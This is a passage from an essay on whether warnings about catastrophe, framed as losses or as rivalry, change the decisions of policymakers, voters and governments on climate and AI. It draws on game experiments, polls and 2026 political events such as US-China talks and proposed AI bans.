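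Only 19 percent of the policymakers at the conference adopted the forecasts almost exactly. Another 61 percent moved towards them, and 18 percent did not move at all. On average, the policymakers' second estimates were closer to their first estimates than to the forecasts. A comparison group of 140 business students began with similar beliefs but moved further towards the forecasts. Active negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the other policymakers.

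Stubbornness is only one possible explanation. Negotiators may have hesitated to give an answer that conflicted with their country's position. They may also have used their expertise to judge whether that emissions path was realistic, although the question asked them to assume it. Still, a warning that changes the beliefs of students or voters may change negotiators' beliefs less.

The policymakers also responded to how the researchers presented the forecasts. Some saw only an average and a range, while others also saw a dot for each model's forecast. The dots brought policymakers' estimates closer to the science but made no significant difference to students, so a trial on students would have missed the improvement. German officials misjudged how ordinary people would respond to a reproachful appeal, so neither policymakers nor the public are a reliable guide to how the other will respond.

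### Playing for other people's money

In the usual collective-risk game, players risk their own money, whereas a government negotiates on behalf of its citizens. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, added representatives to the 2008 climate game. In 15 sessions, 18 students formed six "countries" of three, and one member of each country decided how much of their combined money to contribute. In other sessions, students in groups of six or 18 each decided for themselves. The fair share was still €20 per person, and the risk of loss was 90 percent.

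Every group played three games, and a computer picked the first representatives at random, so elections could not have influenced the first game. Still, only five of the 15 groups with representatives reached the target in that game, compared with nine of the 15 groups of six who played for themselves. A gap that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. But the representatives also contributed significantly less, which is stronger evidence that acting for others made them more competitive.

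The countries then voted on whether to keep their representatives. Representatives who won re-election after the first game had given less than those who lost. When a country re-elected someone who had given less than the fair share, that person usually gave less than the fair share again (in 34 of 42 cases).

Groups with these representatives could still reach the target because others learned to make up the difference. By the third game, 10 of the 15 groups with representatives did so, compared with 13 of the groups of six and seven of the groups of 18, though these differences were not significant. Milinski and colleagues conclude that tough representatives can even help by pushing others to contribute more.

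AI developers would have no such safety margin if a single reckless project could cause the catastrophe. The experiment also did not test the effect of wording, because every group played to avert the same loss.

### Losing control or losing the race

People who want to slow AI down warn that humanity could lose control of it, while people who want to speed it up warn that their country could lose to a rival. The threat of losing to a rival may move a government more, because a government that wins the race keeps most of the advantage, while one that makes AI safer shares the benefit with the whole world.

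In the United States, the rivalry message is official policy. The White House's AI Action Plan begins with the statement that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that "the way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes Cruz, argues that officials and companies use this rivalry strategically to make regulation look like a handicap. Cruz talks about beating China, but a warning about losing to China would carry the same message, so switching between the two would not make the argument more favorable to restraint.

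An early experiment compared messages about this rivalry. Zhang and Dafoe reported it in 2019, several years before chatbots became popular, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. (GovAI is a research group that studies AI policy.) All of the American participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- In the first, a national security official said that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
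- In the second, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- In the third, Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and urged people to use AI for the good of all humanity.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and the other was to cooperate with China even if the US had to give up some of its advantages.

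Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent but not significantly raising agreement with cooperation. The reduction is hard to attribute to the warning about war, because Hawking's article contained the same warning and had no such effect. The nationalist article may have changed little because everyone had already read about the rivalry.

Most participants did not treat the two policies as opposites. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05), even though each question included the policy's possible downsides. A warning can therefore increase support for cooperation among people who still want their country to arm.

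Newer polls suggest rivalry can shift opinion considerably. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans in spring 2025, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Adding a rival changed the situation rather than its description, since a weapon may be more useful against an enemy who also has one.

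Rivalry may also make people more willing to make personal sacrifices. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, and both reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies. The researchers think nationalism explains this, because the effect differed by gender and education. If they are right, messages about rivalry can appeal to people's loyalty to their nation, which is much stronger than the loyalty to humanity that warnings of catastrophe have to rely on.

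But people who hear both arguments are not always swayed most by the fear of falling behind. The University of Maryland's CISSM asked Americans about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Participants read that renouncing such weapons could give enemies an advantage, and that the weapons could get out of control. The arguments for the treaty did better, and 74 percent ended up in favour of it, down from 81 percent in 2024. Most voters in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also preferred stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead.

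These voters were choosing between two losses, and they would not have to answer for the result. A president who accepted limits that a rival then broke could be blamed personally, whereas responsibility for a shared catastrophe would be easier to share with others. A government may therefore be less willing than the public to risk losing the lead.

Talk of rivalry could also change what people expect of the other side. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a researcher asked 42 members of an online group to estimate the chances of several kinds of US-China cooperation on AI. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. They gave higher estimates than the rest, perhaps because a crisis makes cooperation seem more urgent. The sample is far too small to show whether officials would react the same way.

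### What leaders did in 2026

Several leaders and companies warned about advanced AI in 2026, but few accepted a cost to restrain it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly warned about AI that improves itself, but in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The company may not want to be the only one to stop, since its chief executive said in January that he would favour a pause by every competitor. It may also not want to give up its lead.

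*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the technology it warns about. Whether Anthropic should stop alone depends on how its competitors would respond, not on whether it describes the danger as a loss.

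Also in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Both phrases imply a danger without naming one, and neither leader announced a limit on his own country's AI development.

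In July, before these talks, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control agreement. It proposed leaving export controls and American models out of the discussion. Such an exchange could reduce accidents without either side giving up much, which makes it easier to agree on but a poor test of whether they would hold back.

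The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, described the danger more openly on November 30, when he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and said "we need to draw a line in the sand", according to the Prime Minister's Office. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal therefore appeals both to preventing a loss and to sharing a gain. Companies would bear some costs of disclosure and inspection, but Britain has not yet bound itself to anything. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British law.

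The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September, would require the greatest sacrifice. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. Critics say it would also affect some existing systems, as the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) suggests. In December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". But Congress has not passed the act, so the country has not made that sacrifice. Sanders and Casar cannot enact it alone, and the two presidents with the most power to restrain AI used the vaguest language.

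### Other reasons to race or hold back

These cases can't show whether wording matters, because we don't know what the same leaders would have done if the same facts had been described differently. The order of events is also weak evidence. Sanders may have called AI an emergency because he already wanted to ban it, in which case the warning did not cause the policy.

Money can explain much of why companies and governments resist holding back. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that some people who promote the story of a race with China believe it, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America as saying that you can "attach the word China to anything" in Washington and get it done. A company that hopes to sell shares also has a reason to avoid a costly pause, whatever its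 directors think about the danger.

Elections could push politicians toward or away from limits on AI. In a June 2026 poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 74 percent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. A politician might therefore propose strict limits to win votes, without being more worried about catastrophe. Another might avoid limits for fear of being blamed if jobs or military advantages went to a rival.

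Real incidents give people evidence of danger as well as alarming them. In August 2026, the consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages about catastrophic AI risk in focus groups. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and participants treated the danger as conjecture. The second replaced those names with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the danger then seemed real to them. Both scripts warned of a loss, but only the second gave people an example of what could go wrong. Although the two rounds were not a randomised comparison, they show why the timing of a policy is weak evidence about the effect of a warning's wording.

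A government that had refused to slow down might also sign an agreement, without hearing any new warning, once inspectors could detect cheating by a rival. An observer who looked only at the government's speeches could then wrongly credit its rhetoric.

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to give leaders the same facts in different words and then observe a decision that requires some sacrifice. For example, they could send every member of the US Congress a briefing on an AI safety bill. Half would read how the bill changes the chance of a catastrophe, and half would read how it changes the chance of avoiding one. The researchers could then count how many members in each group publicly sponsored the bill.

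Even this experiment would be too small to detect a modest effect. Congress has 535 members, so each version would reach about 267. If 10 percent sponsored the bill after reading one version, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if about 18 percent did so after reading the other. Members also talk to one another, which would make any difference between the versions harder to detect. The same method would not work for AI companies, because only a handful of them build the most advanced systems.
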